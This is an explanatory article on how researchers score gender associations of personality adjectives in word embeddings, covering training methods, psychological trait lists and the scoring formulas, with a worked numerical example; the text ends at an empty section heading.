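# Gendered personality adjectives in word embeddings: how the associations are measured and what they mean

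## What is a word embedding, and why might it record gender stereotypes?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A computer program calculates the numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs in a large body of text, the corpus, so words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Each vector can be treated as a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, which lets researchers measure how close words are to each other. Researchers have done this with trait adjectives, which describe a person's character, to see, for example, whether "emotional" is closer to "she", "her" and "daughter" or to "he", "him" and "son". *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) gives "honorable" as an example of a word that would be close to "man", and "submissive" as one that would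 be closer to "woman". The usual interpretation is that such distances reflect stereotypes among the people who wrote the text, but whether this is right depends largely on how the vectors are produced.

The idea behind word embeddings dates from the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both occur near "eye" and "examined". In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) pair this idea with work from the same decade by the psychologist Charles Osgood. He described each word with three numbers for how pleasant it is, how much emotion it provokes and how much control it suggests. Those numbers place the word at a point in space. An embedding also represents a word as a point, but its coordinates come from the words that appear near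 it in text, not from people's ratings.

### From a sentence to a vector

A program that learns embeddings processes each word with its context window, a set number of words on either side. In the sentence "The nurse spoke in a gentle voice to the child", a window of two gives "gentle" the context "in", "a", "voice" and "to". A window of four adds "nurse", "spoke", "the" and "child". According to Jurafsky and Martin, short windows tend to place words of the same kind close together, while long windows do this for words on the same topic. In their example, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools with a window of two, and "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" with a window of five.

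The simplest embedding is a row of counts. The row for "gentle" has one column for every word in the vocabulary, and each time "voice" appears in the window around "gentle", the program adds one to the "voice" column. The row often has 10,000 to 50,000 columns, and nearly all of them contain zero. Newer methods compress the same kind of information into between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself.

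The best known of these methods is word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). It has two forms. Skip-gram takes a word, such as "gentle", and predicts the words around it. CBOW, short for continuous bag of words, predicts the middle word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors, such as those for "nurse", "spoke" and "voice". Averaging discards the order of the surrounding words.

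Skip-gram is worth following more closely, in the version with negative sampling that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, added the same year. Every word begins with a vector of random numbers. The program takes a real pair from the sentence, say "gentle" and "voice", and makes a few false pairs by drawing words at random, say "gentle" and "carburettor". For each pair it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, and the program turns it into a probability that the pair is real:

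P(real pair) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

Here w is the vector of "gentle" and c is the vector of the other word. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of one half, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. The program then adjusts the numbers in the vectors slightly to raise the real pair's score and lower the false pairs' scores, and moves on to the next word. When training ends, researchers keep the vectors and discard the guesses.

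Skip-gram stores two vectors for each word, one for when it is in the middle of the window and one for when it is context. If "gentle" and "tender" both often stand before "voice", training pulls their middle vectors towards the context vector of "voice". Their middle vectors therefore become more similar, even if no sentence contains both words.

GloVe, a method from 2014, first counts how often words occur near each other in the whole corpus. The example sentence adds to the counts for "gentle" with "voice", "gentle" with "nurse" and so on. The program then looks for vectors that reproduce the ratios between the resulting probabilities, such as how much more likely "voice" is near "gentle" than near "ambitious". A third method, fastText, extends skip-gram by adding up vectors for fragments of a word. The three-letter fragments of "gentle" are "gen", "ent", "ntl" and "tle", which all occur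 in "gentleman" too, so the vectors for the two words are built partly from the same fragment vectors because of their spelling alone.

All of these are static embeddings: each word gets one fixed vector, and gentle voices, gentle slopes and gentle reminders share a single address. (Language models compute a new vector for each occurrence, a contextual embedding, which is a different object.)

### What "close" means

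The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, which is useful because frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Jurafsky and Martin give an example based on raw counts of three context words, "pie", "data" and "computer", in which "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

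Words that share contexts tend to get high cosines whatever their meanings. "Gentle" and "rough", for example, are opposites, yet both describe voices, hands and handling. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) therefore oversimplifies a little when it describes the two ends of the cosine scale as opposite and identical meaning.

Euclidean distance, the other common measure, is the length of the straight line between two points. When all the vectors have the same length, both measures rank a word's neighbours in the same order.

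In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out that "nurse" is close to "woman" and also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to people. A single distance is therefore weak evidence of a gender association. They treat a difference between the two distances as a sign of bias. A gender score measures that difference, using one of several formulas.

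### Two kinds of association

In the example sentence about the nurse, "gentle" and "voice" occur near each other, which is a first-order association. "Gentle" and "she" can have a second-order association, which means that they occur in similar contexts, whether or not they occur together. The example sentence contains no word for a woman or a man, but suppose that in other sentences in the corpus, "she" occurs near "nurse", "voice" and "child" more often than "he" does. Then "gentle" and "she" share neighbours, and training can move their vectors closer together even if no sentence in the corpus describes a woman as gentle.

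Links between words that never appear together are common. *A Latent Semantic Analysis of Gender Stereotype-Consistency and Narrowness in American English* (Lenton, Sedikides and Bruder) cites a study of an older embedding method in which 99% of the word pairs compared never appeared in the same paragraph. It also cites a French corpus of 24 million words in which "internet" and "web" never occurred together, though they are closely related.

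Bolukbasi and colleagues give a good reason to use second-order information. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is far more frequent than "male quarterback", because writers mention gender when it is unexpected and otherwise leave it out. Counting direct co-occurrences would therefore make "nurse" seem more male than "quarterback", but in the embedding "nurse" lies closer to "female".

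Including indirect, or second-order, associations makes the score harder to interpret. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) argues that an embedding score cannot show whether a bias comes from words that appear side by side or from longer chains of shared neighbours. It also says that second-order measures work better when data are sparse, while first-order measures need longer lists of synonyms and word forms to compensate. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) set out a method for tracing an embedding's bias to its sources in the training text, and its sensitivity analysis found that second-order effects make an important contribution to a standard bias score.

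Researchers disagree about which kind of association measures bias better. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) reports that first-order association correlated more strongly with employment statistics, such as the share of nurses who are women, in all three types of word representation and both text collections tested. The researchers used smoothed estimates reconstructed from embeddings rather than raw counts. No census records how many gentle people are women, so the result does not settle which measure suits adjectives.

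### Stereotypes, agency and communion

A stereotype here is a widely shared belief about what the members of a group are like, such as "women are emotional". Psychologists sort much of the content of gender stereotypes into agency (assertiveness, ambition and independence), which people stereotypically ascribe to men, and communion (warmth, care and concern for others), which they ascribe to women.

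*Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time* (Bhatia and Bhatia, 2021) explains why people associate some traits with women and others with men by using social role theory, an influential account that Alice Eagly and colleagues developed. According to the theory, people repeatedly see women cooking and looking after children and men pursuing careers outside the home, so they come to believe that each sex has the traits its roles seem to require.

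A well-known experiment from 1984, which Lenton and colleagues summarise, is fairly strong evidence that people infer traits from roles, at least when they judge strangers from a description. Participants thought homemakers especially kind and full-time employees competitive, whether the person was a man or a woman. They ascribed different traits to men and women only when they weren't told the person's role.

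People also use stereotypes as standards for how men and women should behave. Bhatia and Bhatia cite research in which people judged women who opened a negotiation as less nice and more demanding, and were less willing to work with them. Fathers who took on caregiving were harassed more at work than traditional fathers.

### From text to belief

Word embeddings may record gender stereotypes because they are trained on human writing. People associate women with gentleness, for example, and the association shapes what they write. Training compresses the patterns in their writing into vectors. We can then measure the association by comparing how far "gentle" lies from the words for women and from the words for men.

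It is an assumption that writing mirrors people's associations. Bhatia and Bhatia state it openly, as an insight from linguistics: "Natural language use reflects the associations that people have in their minds." The phrase "male nurse" is a counterexample, since it puts "male" next to a job associated with women, even if the embedding as a whole still captures the usual association. People also write down what they see. If most of the nurses in a newspaper's stories are women, a reporter with no opinions about female character will still put "she" near "nurse". Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, allow for this, and describe some of the regularities they found as accurate reflections of how women and men are distributed across careers. Lenton and colleagues argue that a pattern can match the facts and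 still be a stereotype, since stereotypes vary in accuracy. That is fair, but we still can't tell from the distance between two words whether it reflects a belief or an observation.

The compression is the best understood part of the argument because it is mathematical. Word2vec in effect approximates a weighted table of co-occurrence counts. But the compression also distorts the statistics of the text. Jurafsky and Martin report that gendered words are more gendered in embeddings than in those statistics.

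Inferring meaning from an embedding's geometry also depends on an assumption about what meaning is. Joanna Bryson (2016), one of Caliskan's co-authors, says that their work builds on the hypothesis that meaning is "no more or less than how a word is used". The psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson argue instead that a symbol gets its meaning from something other than more symbols, such as experience of the thing it names. Lenton and colleagues concede that, on this view, their own results may show only how American English represents women and men. Defenders of the usage hypothesis can point out that embeddings successfully predict which words people judge to be related and which word comes to mind after another. The geometry therefore tracks human associations in general, but any particular association, such as that between "gentle" and "woman", has to be checked separately.

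Text may also influence people. Caliskan and colleagues raise the possibility that exposure to everyday language is enough to produce the biases they measured. The vectors would look the same whether the text reflected people's biases or caused them.

### How the research began

Researchers looked for gender stereotypes in trait adjectives before word2vec existed, but the first result was discouraging. In 2009, Lenton and colleagues applied latent semantic analysis to nearly 11 million words of American school and college reading. This method, from around 1990, reduces a table of which words occur in which documents to the few hundred dimensions along which the data vary most. They compared 118 role words and trait words with "man", "he" and "him" on one side and "woman", "she" and "her" on the other. The role words followed the pattern social role theory would suggest, and whether a role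 was stereotypically male or female accounted for 61% of the relevant variance. For trait words, such as "gentle" and "emotional", the figure was 6%, and the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that trait words have more senses and apply less exclusively to people. Their corpus was also much smaller than the Google News text that Mikolov and colleagues later used, which had about 6 billion words.

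In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They projected occupations onto a gender axis, the direction between "she" and "he" in the embedding space. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male extreme. They also used the embedding to generate analogies and asked ten crowd workers whether each one reflected a gender stereotype. One analogy that at least half the workers judged stereotypical contained two trait adjectives, pairing "she" with "charming" and "he" with "affable".

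In a 2017 *Science* paper, Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words into paired categories. WEAT replaces reaction times with the cosine similarity between word vectors. In a GloVe embedding of web text, they found that female names lay closer to words for family and male names closer to words for careers.

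Neither paper was designed to study character. Garg and colleagues studied it later in 2017, using 300 adjectives that people had scored for gender stereotypes in studies published in 1977 and 1990. They dropped 70 that were too rare in their historical corpus and compared the scores for the other 230 with embeddings from the matching decades. Bhatia and Bhatia took their traits from psychologists' established scales so that they could compare their results with survey research on gender stereotypes.

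## Where do the lists of personality adjectives come from?

An embedding has a vector for every reasonably common word in its corpus but doesn't label the ones that describe personality, so researchers need a separate list, which most take from psychology. Some psychologists chose adjectives because people associate them with women or with men. Others tried to cover the whole English vocabulary of personality, regardless of gender. Researchers can use a gendered list to test whether an embedding reflects known stereotypes, while a broad list also lets them find associations that nobody predicted.

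### Lists built from gender stereotypes

The best-known list is the Bem Sex Role Inventory (BSRI), a questionnaire by the psychologist Sandra Bem. In *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny* (1974), Bem started with a pool of characteristics that seemed masculine or feminine and added 200 that seemed neither. Judges rated how desirable each one was for a man or for a woman on a scale from 1 to 7. Male judges gave the masculine items an average of 5.59 for a man and less than 3 for a woman. The finished questionnaire has 20 masculine, 20 feminine and 20 neutral items.

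Bem's judges reported what a man or a woman ought to be like, which psychologists call a prescriptive stereotype. A descriptive stereotype is a belief about what men and women are like. Someone may think women are emotional without thinking that they should be. Bem was also looking for a difference between the ratings for men and for women, which may explain why "gullible" and "childlike" are on the feminine list. Few people admire gullibility in anyone, but the judges may have minded it less in a woman.

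Janet Spence and Robert Helmreich's 1978 Personal Attributes Questionnaire (PAQ) combines the two kinds of stereotype. Bhatia and Bhatia quote its aim of collecting "socially desirable attributes stereotypically considered to differentiate males and females". Each item therefore had to be a trait that people approved of and thought more typical of one sex. The PAQ has 24 items, each with its own five-point scale, such as "not at all emotional" to "very emotional".

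People who fill in the BSRI or the PAQ describe themselves, not women or men in general. In *Two Traditions of Research on Gender Identity*, Wood and Eagly (2015) place both questionnaires in the classic personality approach, which treats gender identity in terms of communal and agentic traits. Embedding researchers use the questionnaires' adjectives, but not to measure a person's gender identity.

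Mary Ann Cejka and Alice Eagly compiled their list for a 1999 study of occupations, in which participants rated how necessary each of 56 attributes was for success in a given job. The attributes came from earlier ratings analyzed with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. The list has a masculine and a feminine group for each of three kinds of attribute: personality, cognitive and physical. Many of the attributes are insults, such as "spineless" and "servile" on the feminine side and "greedy" and "dictatorial" on the masculine side, so the list can hardly describe how people ought to be. Bhatia and Bhatia point out that psychologists have examined its properties less than those of the BSRI and the PAQ, because Cejka and Eagly weren't trying to create a scale.

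John Williams and Deborah Best instead used the 300 words of the Adjective Check List, a general form for describing people, and asked participants how far each word was associated with women or with men. Garg and colleagues compared these ratings, from 1977 and 1990, with embeddings. Williams and Best's list is a hybrid, because the words were there before anyone asked about gender and only the scores record a stereotype. It includes words with no obvious association with either gender, such as "forgetful", "methodical" and "thorough".

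Hosoda and Stone, in *Current gender stereotypes and their evaluative content* (2000), also started with 300 attributes. They had 173 undergraduates rate the attributes for gender and another 57 people rate them for favourability. George, Chew and Needell (2023) brought a much shorter set of "key" masculine and feminine traits from this study into embedding research in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*. The masculine words include "handsome", which is not a personality trait.

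Tests often mix descriptive and prescriptive words. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) merges five lists from the stereotype literature, including Bem's, Williams and Best's, and one from a study of what women and men should and shouldn't be. This probably doesn't distort the scores much, since "girls are gentle" and "girls should be gentle" put the same words near each other. But with the words mixed, we can't tell from a high score whether writers were describing women or saying how they should be.

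### Lists built to cover personality

The broad lists descend from a 1936 project in which Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert set out to collect the English words that distinguish one person from another. Warren Norman revised the collection in 1967, and Lewis Goldberg studied 1,710 adjectives in 1982. *Personality Trait Descriptors* (2022), by Condon, Coughlin and Weston, contains the latest version, which has 2,818 adjectives and reports how many American adults know each one.

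Even a list this long depends on someone's judgment about what counts as personality. Saucier recounts that Allport and Odbert separated words for temporary states and social evaluations from those they considered true traits. "Worried" would usually count as a state and "sexy" as an evaluation, but one of the main embedding studies used a list of traits that includes both.

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, wanted traits that nobody had assumed in advance to be masculine or feminine, so they took 627 from the psychologist Dean Peabody. Peabody (1987), in *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives*, reports sorting only 571 terms into categories. The other 56 may come from another stage of his selection or from somewhere else. His judges rated similarity of meaning. They placed 114 adjectives on 57 scales, each running between two opposites,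 and were not asked about gender.

Bailey and colleagues used a list of 587 traits that goes back to Goldberg's 1982 work and that personality researchers reanalysed in 2020. Garg and colleagues used Williams and Best's words only for comparisons with human ratings. For their other adjective analyses, they used a larger list, mostly from Gunkel's *638 Primary Personality Traits* (1987). It is a loose collection that includes "political", "criminal" and "dry" alongside "courageous" and "shy".

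### What gets lost on the way into an embedding

A static embedding usually stores single words, and many questionnaire items are phrases, so Bhatia and Bhatia could use only 11 of the BSRI's 20 masculine items and 15 of its 20 feminine ones. The masculine losses matter more because they include both of Bem's leadership items, "has leadership abilities" and "acts as a leader". "Makes decisions easily", "willing to take a stand" and "self-sufficient" are also lost. The remaining masculine items include "athletic", "analytical" and "masculine", but no word for leading other people. The feminine losses include "eager to soothe hurt feelings" and "sensitive to the needs of others", but "compassionate" and "sympathetic" remain and express much of the same meaning.

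Only six masculine and six feminine words remain from the PAQ. They include three pairs of opposites, each with one masculine and one feminine word: "rough" and "gentle", "active" and "passive", and "dominant" and "submissive". Each pair apparently comes from the two ends of a single question, which would explain why the list includes "submissive" even though the questionnaire is about desirable attributes.

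After this pruning, the questionnaires' published reliability no longer applies. People who took the BSRI twice, four weeks apart, got similar scores, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.94. This is good evidence that people score consistently on the whole questionnaire, but it isn't evidence of how 26 of its words behave in a vector space.

Rare words are the other large group to be dropped, because a program can't learn a reliable vector from a handful of occurrences. For this reason, Garg and colleagues kept only 230 of Williams and Best's 300 adjectives. Charlesworth and colleagues lost far more, since their seven collections of speech, books and television scripts had only about 2 to 40 million words each, and one consisted of small children talking to their parents. Of their 627 traits, 541 appeared in at least one collection, 170 in at least five and 54 in all seven. They reported mainly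 on the 170, and their conclusions held when they used the 541 or the 54 instead. The remaining words are common in everyday talk, such as "bossy", "grumpy" and "messy".

Bailey and colleagues had 630 billion words of web text, so they did not have to drop any adjectives for being too rare. They removed 47 exaggerated forms, such as "overambitious", along with "masculine" and "feminine", which left 538. They also removed repetitions and occupations from their merged stereotype list and split phrases where they could, so that "polite and well-mannered" became two entries. These changes reduced the list from 316 entries to 178.

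| List | Are or ought to be? | Original size | Size in an embedding study | Sample words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSRI | Ought to be | 20 masculine, 20 feminine, 20 neutral | 11 masculine, 15 feminine (Bhatia and Bhatia) | assertive, forceful; tender, yielding |
| PAQ | Both | 24 items | 6 masculine, 6 feminine (Bhatia and Bhatia) | independent, rough; kind, submissive |
| Cejka and Eagly | Are | 56 attributes | 21 masculine, 27 feminine (Bhatia and Bhatia) | daring, boastful; nurturing, whiny |
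| Williams and Best | Are | 300 | 230 (Garg and colleagues) | enterprising, fickle, thorough |
| Key traits from Hosoda and Stone | Are | 21 | 10 masculine, 8 feminine (George and colleagues) | tough, arrogant; sentimental, fussy |
| Peabody | Gender not asked | 571 or 627 | 170 (Charlesworth and colleagues) | stubborn, tidy, curious |
| Goldberg's 587 | Gender not asked | 587 | 538 (Bailey and colleagues) | candid, gullible, outspoken |

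### Three adjectives across the lists

"Emotional", "ambitious" and "gentle" are standard examples of gendered traits, but the lists differ on them. The next table shows where each word appears in the versions that embedding researchers used.

| List | emotional | ambitious | gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSRI | absent | masculine | feminine |
| PAQ | feminine | absent | feminine |
| Cejka and Eagly | absent | absent | feminine |
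| Key traits from Hosoda and Stone | feminine | absent | absent |
| Williams and Best | present | present | present |
| Peabody | absent | present | present |

"Gentle" has the widest support. "Ambitious" is on only one of the four lists that sort words into masculine and feminine, the BSRI, whose judges rated what is desirable in a man. "Emotional" is on two of the three lists that record what women are thought to be like, the PAQ and Hosoda and Stone's key traits, but not on Cejka and Eagly's. It is also missing from the BSRI, which would make sense if people in the 1970s thought women were emotional but did not especially want them to be. However, Spence and Helmreich counted being emotional as desirable.

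A study's results for these words therefore depend partly on which psychologist's list it used. A test that "used the BSRI" may not have covered "emotional", which is also missing from Charlesworth and colleagues' 170 traits.

### Does a gendered list only find what someone put into it?

The feminine words of the BSRI, such as "tender", are on the list because judges had already linked them with women. Testing whether these words lie closer to "she" than to "he" can therefore only confirm known stereotypes. If writers also associate "punctual" with women, a researcher who looks up only the listed words will miss it. The researcher also can't tell how much of the vocabulary of personality is gendered, because the test covers only words where an association was likely. Charlesworth and colleagues similarly warn that a sample of stereotypes gives misleading estimates if it doesn't represent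 the full range.

The objection is right about discovery, but it doesn't make confirmation worthless. The judges who supplied the list and the people who wrote the corpus were doing different things, so the associations in the vectors can differ from the judges' views, which means the test isn't circular. For example, Lenton and colleagues found no significant effect for stereotyped traits in 2009, and Bhatia and Bhatia found none for Cejka and Eagly's cognitive words.

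Bhatia and Bhatia also used established scales so that they could compare their results with survey research, and they criticise Garg and colleagues for not using such scales. The criticism is a little unfair, because the Williams and Best ratings that Garg and colleagues used are also a psychological measure, but it does apply to the looser list they used for most of their work on adjectives.

"Masculine" and "feminine" are connected with men and women by definition, so finding that connection is not evidence of a stereotype. Bailey and colleagues removed both words, as did George and colleagues. Bhatia and Bhatia kept them, and they make up one word in 11 and one in 15 of the BSRI lists. This probably had little effect on their averages, since the gap between masculine and feminine words was 0.048 for the BSRI and 0.050 for the PAQ, which contains neither word. Garg and colleagues were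 inconsistent, excluding "fireman" and "mailman" from their occupations as intrinsically gendered but keeping "masculine", "feminine" and "effeminate" among the adjectives. When they compared embedding scores with human ratings, the two could hardly disagree on these three adjectives.

With a broad list, researchers don't have to decide in advance which gender each trait is associated with. Charlesworth and colleagues could therefore score every trait and report what proportion leaned towards either gender. But a score doesn't show whether people hold the association as a stereotype, so researchers still need human judgements. Bailey and colleagues had three coders look at each of their 538 traits, and counted as stereotypical only the 145 on which all three agreed. Three people's opinions are thin evidence, so the researchers repeated the test with their 178 words from the stereotype literature,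 whose labels rest on ratings from thousands of participants. They found the same pattern, so for that finding, at least, it made little difference whether the list was broad or gendered.

Researchers can also choose words by the trait they describe, whichever group the person belongs to. Gandalf Nicolas, Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske built dictionaries this way. They labelled several hundred words by hand for sociability, morality, agency and ability, and then extended the lists automatically, as described in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2022). The labels are based on theories about stereotypes of many kinds of groups, including the rich, the old and immigrants. A researcher can test whether sociable words lie closer to words for women and may well find that they don't.

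Bhatia and Bhatia ran a similar test on traits that Geoffrey Goodwin and colleagues had scored for warmth, morality and competence. The competence words were significantly associated with men, but the warmth and morality words had no significant association with either gender. Warmth is supposed to be the core of the feminine stereotype, and the BSRI classes "warm" and "affectionate" as feminine. Lists of words that judges already considered feminine may therefore exaggerate how closely warmth in general is associated with women in text, though one non-significant result is weak evidence for that.

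The dictionaries' categories come from a theory, so they can't reveal a stereotype that falls outside them. In the hand-labelled part, each word has a value for warmth or competence but not both, so "smart" has no warmth value. Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide the categories. Fraser and colleagues combine agency and ability into competence, which is risky for gender in particular. Bhatia and Bhatia cite American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 in which people came to see women as more competent but no more agentic. A score that combines the two would hide that difference.

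## How is an adjective's gender score calculated?

To calculate gender scores, researchers choose the gender terms, prepare the vectors, and do some short arithmetic for each adjective. They then combine the scores of many adjectives and judge whether the result could be due to chance. They also have to choose which gender positive scores represent. Here a positive score always means that the adjective lies closer to the male terms, as in Bhatia and Bhatia's work. Garg and colleagues and George and colleagues use positive scores for women, so anyone comparing published scores has to check the sign first.

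### Gender terms and vectors

Garg and colleagues use 20 terms for each gender: pronouns such as "he" and "hers", family words such as "uncle" and "niece", and general nouns such as "boy" and "women". One of the female terms is "femen", apparently a mistake for "females", and Bhatia and Bhatia's list repeats it. Charlesworth and colleagues use 13 terms for each gender. They kept only terms that appear in child speech, so their lists include "mommy" and "grandpa".

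Using a single pair such as "man" and "woman" would be risky, because "man" can also mean people in general. Other words have their own quirks, and averaging over several words reduces the effect of these quirks. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, follow earlier work in requiring at least eight words per group.

The researcher then looks up a vector for every adjective and every gender term, usually after some preparation. Charlesworth and colleagues reduce words to their root forms before training, so that "running" counts as "run" and each vector is based on more occurrences. In Russian, adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, and the feminine form of any adjective would lie closer to words for women for grammatical reasons alone. *The Echoes of the 'I'* (Smirnov, 2024) therefore converts each adjective and noun to a single form. Very rare words can have vectors of only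 zeros, so their cosines can't be computed, because the formula divides by the vector's length. Wolfe and colleagues had to replace "calculus" with "calculation" in historical embeddings for this reason.

### Formulas for a single adjective

The simplest rule takes the adjective's average cosine similarity with the male terms and subtracts its average with the female terms:

s(w) = mean cos(w, m) − mean cos(w, f)

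Here w is the adjective's vector, m stands for each male term in turn and f for each female term. An adjective whose cosine averages 0.30 with the male terms and 0.35 with the female terms scores −0.05. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) found an average cosine of 0.192 between randomly sampled vectors in a GloVe embedding, so a cosine of 0.2 with "woman" would by itself be unremarkable in that embedding.

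SC-WEAT, the single-category form of the Word Embedding Association Test, divides this difference by a standard deviation:

SC-WEAT(w) = [mean cos(w, m) − mean cos(w, f)] / SD of cos(w, x) over all gender terms x

Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the ranking of two adjectives. Suppose one adjective has cosines of 0.30 and 0.32 with two male terms, and 0.34 and 0.36 with two female terms. The difference between the mean cosines is −0.04, the standard deviation is 0.022 and the SC-WEAT score is −1.79. Another adjective has cosines of 0.10 and 0.50 with the male terms, and 0.20 and 0.60 with the female terms. Its difference is larger, −0.10, but its cosines are so scattered that its score is only −0.49.

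Charlesworth and colleagues use the name SC-WEAT for a different calculation. They work out s for each word in a group, such as a trait and its synonyms, then divide the average of these values by their standard deviation. The result is large when the synonyms all lean the same way by similar amounts. It has no upper limit, whereas the version above can't exceed 2 when there are equally many male and female terms. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

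Garg and colleagues use distances. They average the vectors of the male terms into a single vector M, do the same for the female terms to get F, and compare how far the adjective is from each. With the sign that Bhatia and Bhatia use, the relative Euclidean distance is:

EB(w) = ‖w − F‖ − ‖w − M‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so ‖w − F‖ is the straight-line distance from the adjective to the female average. An adjective that is 1.2 from the female average and 1.1 from the male average scores 0.1.

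Projection on a gender axis instead uses the direction that runs from the female to the male terms. With one pair of terms, the researcher subtracts "woman" from "man" and scales the result to length 1. With several pairs, the usual choice is the first principal component of the differences, the single direction that fits them best. Calling this axis b, the score is the dot product:

projection(w) = w · b

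The score shows how far along the axis the adjective lies. If researchers first scale the adjective's vector w to length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between the adjective and the axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure of direct bias takes the absolute value of this cosine and raises it to a power that sets how strict the measure is. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the measure shows how strong a gender association is but not whether it is masculine or feminine.

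Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed leaving the adjective at its original length. They call the result the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a single pair of gender terms it is:

RIPA(w) = w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖

RIPA needs paired terms, such as "uncle" and "aunt", because it starts from the difference within each pair. The cosine and distance rules only need two groups of terms.

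The nearest-neighbour count doesn't use the adjective's own similarity to the gender terms at all. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, take the 100 words closest to the target word and use the cosine difference to sort them into male-leaning and female-leaning:

NBM(w) = (male-leaning neighbours − female-leaning neighbours) / 100

If 30 of the neighbours of "gentle" lean male and 70 lean female, "gentle" scores −0.4. An adjective could be equally similar to "man" and "woman" and still get this score because of its neighbours. A neighbour with a barely measurable lean counts as much as one with a strong lean.

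### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show how the rules work. Let "man" be (0.8, 0.6) and "woman" be (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Let "gentle" be (0.3, 0.9), which has length 0.949, and "tender" be (0.15, 0.45), which points in the same direction but is half as long.

The dot product of "gentle" and "man" is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.78. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives a cosine of 0.822. With "woman", the dot product is 0.90 and the cosine is 0.949. Subtracting the second cosine from the first, before rounding, gives a score of −0.126. "Tender" gets the same score because its vector differs from that of "gentle" only in length, which the cosine ignores.

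RIPA subtracts "woman" from "man" to get (0.2, −0.2), then scales the result to length 1, which gives (0.707, −0.707). The dot product of this vector with "gentle" is −0.424, and with "tender" it is −0.212, exactly half.

"Gentle" is 0.316 from "woman" and 0.583 from "man", so its relative distance score is −0.267. "Tender" is 0.570 from "woman" and 0.667 from "man", so its score is −0.097.

| Adjective | Length | Cosine difference | RIPA | Relative distance |
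|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 0.949 | −0.126 | −0.424 | −0.267 |
| tender | 0.474 | −0.126 | −0.212 | −0.097 |
| either word, scaled to length 1 | 1 | −0.126 | −0.447 | −0.276 |

All the rules place "gentle" and "tender" on the female side, but which one scores as more feminine depends on the rule, entirely because of vector length. RIPA measures how far a word's vector extends along the gender axis, so halving the vector's length halves its score.

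Relative distance doesn't change in proportion to the length of a word's vector. When "man" and "woman" have the same length, the score equals 2 w · (m − f) divided by the sum of the word's distances to the two terms. Halving the vector for "gentle" halves the top of this fraction, from −0.24 to −0.12, but also moves the word further from both gender terms, so the sum of the distances rises from 0.899 to 1.237. The score therefore shrinks by more than half, from −0.267 to −0.097. Lengthening a vector can also weaken the score. A word at (0.6, 1.8), twice as long as "gentle", would score −0.217.

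Scaling every vector to length 1 makes "gentle" and "tender" identical, so every rule gives them the same score. The rules still produce numbers of different sizes, but for a single pair of gender terms, RIPA then equals the cosine difference divided by a constant, so the two rank all adjectives in the same order. Relative distance ranks them in nearly the same order. Garg and colleagues scaled all their vectors and found correlations of 0.994 to 0.998 between their distance scores for gender and a version based on dot products. Bhatia and Bhatia adopted the data and method of Garg and colleagues, although their own four-step description doesn't mention scaling.

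Averaging several gender terms can make the vectors differ in length again. The average of two vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.87 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0.98 if they are 20 degrees apart. If the male terms are more scattered than the female terms, the male average is shorter. An adjective with the same mean cosine to both groups then lies slightly closer to the male average, and the distance rule gives it a positive score. A correlation wouldn't reveal a shift that affected all adjectives equally. In Garg and colleagues' data, occupations with about as many women as men had scores near zero, so the shift was probably small.

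Ethayarajh and colleagues argue against scaling the vectors. Training fits the dot products of unscaled vectors to co-occurrence statistics, so they relate directly to the corpus. If an adjective is equally associated with "man" and "woman" in the text, its dot products with the two words are equal. But if "man" is more frequent and has a longer vector, the adjective's cosine with "man" is lower, so the cosine difference makes the neutral adjective look feminine. They concede that this often goes unnoticed for gender, since words such as "boy" and "girl" are about equally common in most corpora.

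RIPA's link to the corpus is useful for studying how training changes an association. For ranking adjectives, scaling seems safer, because without it an adjective can score near zero just because its vector is short. The choice of rule can matter more with real vectors than in this example, as Du and colleagues found when they compared three rules.

### What a relative score leaves out

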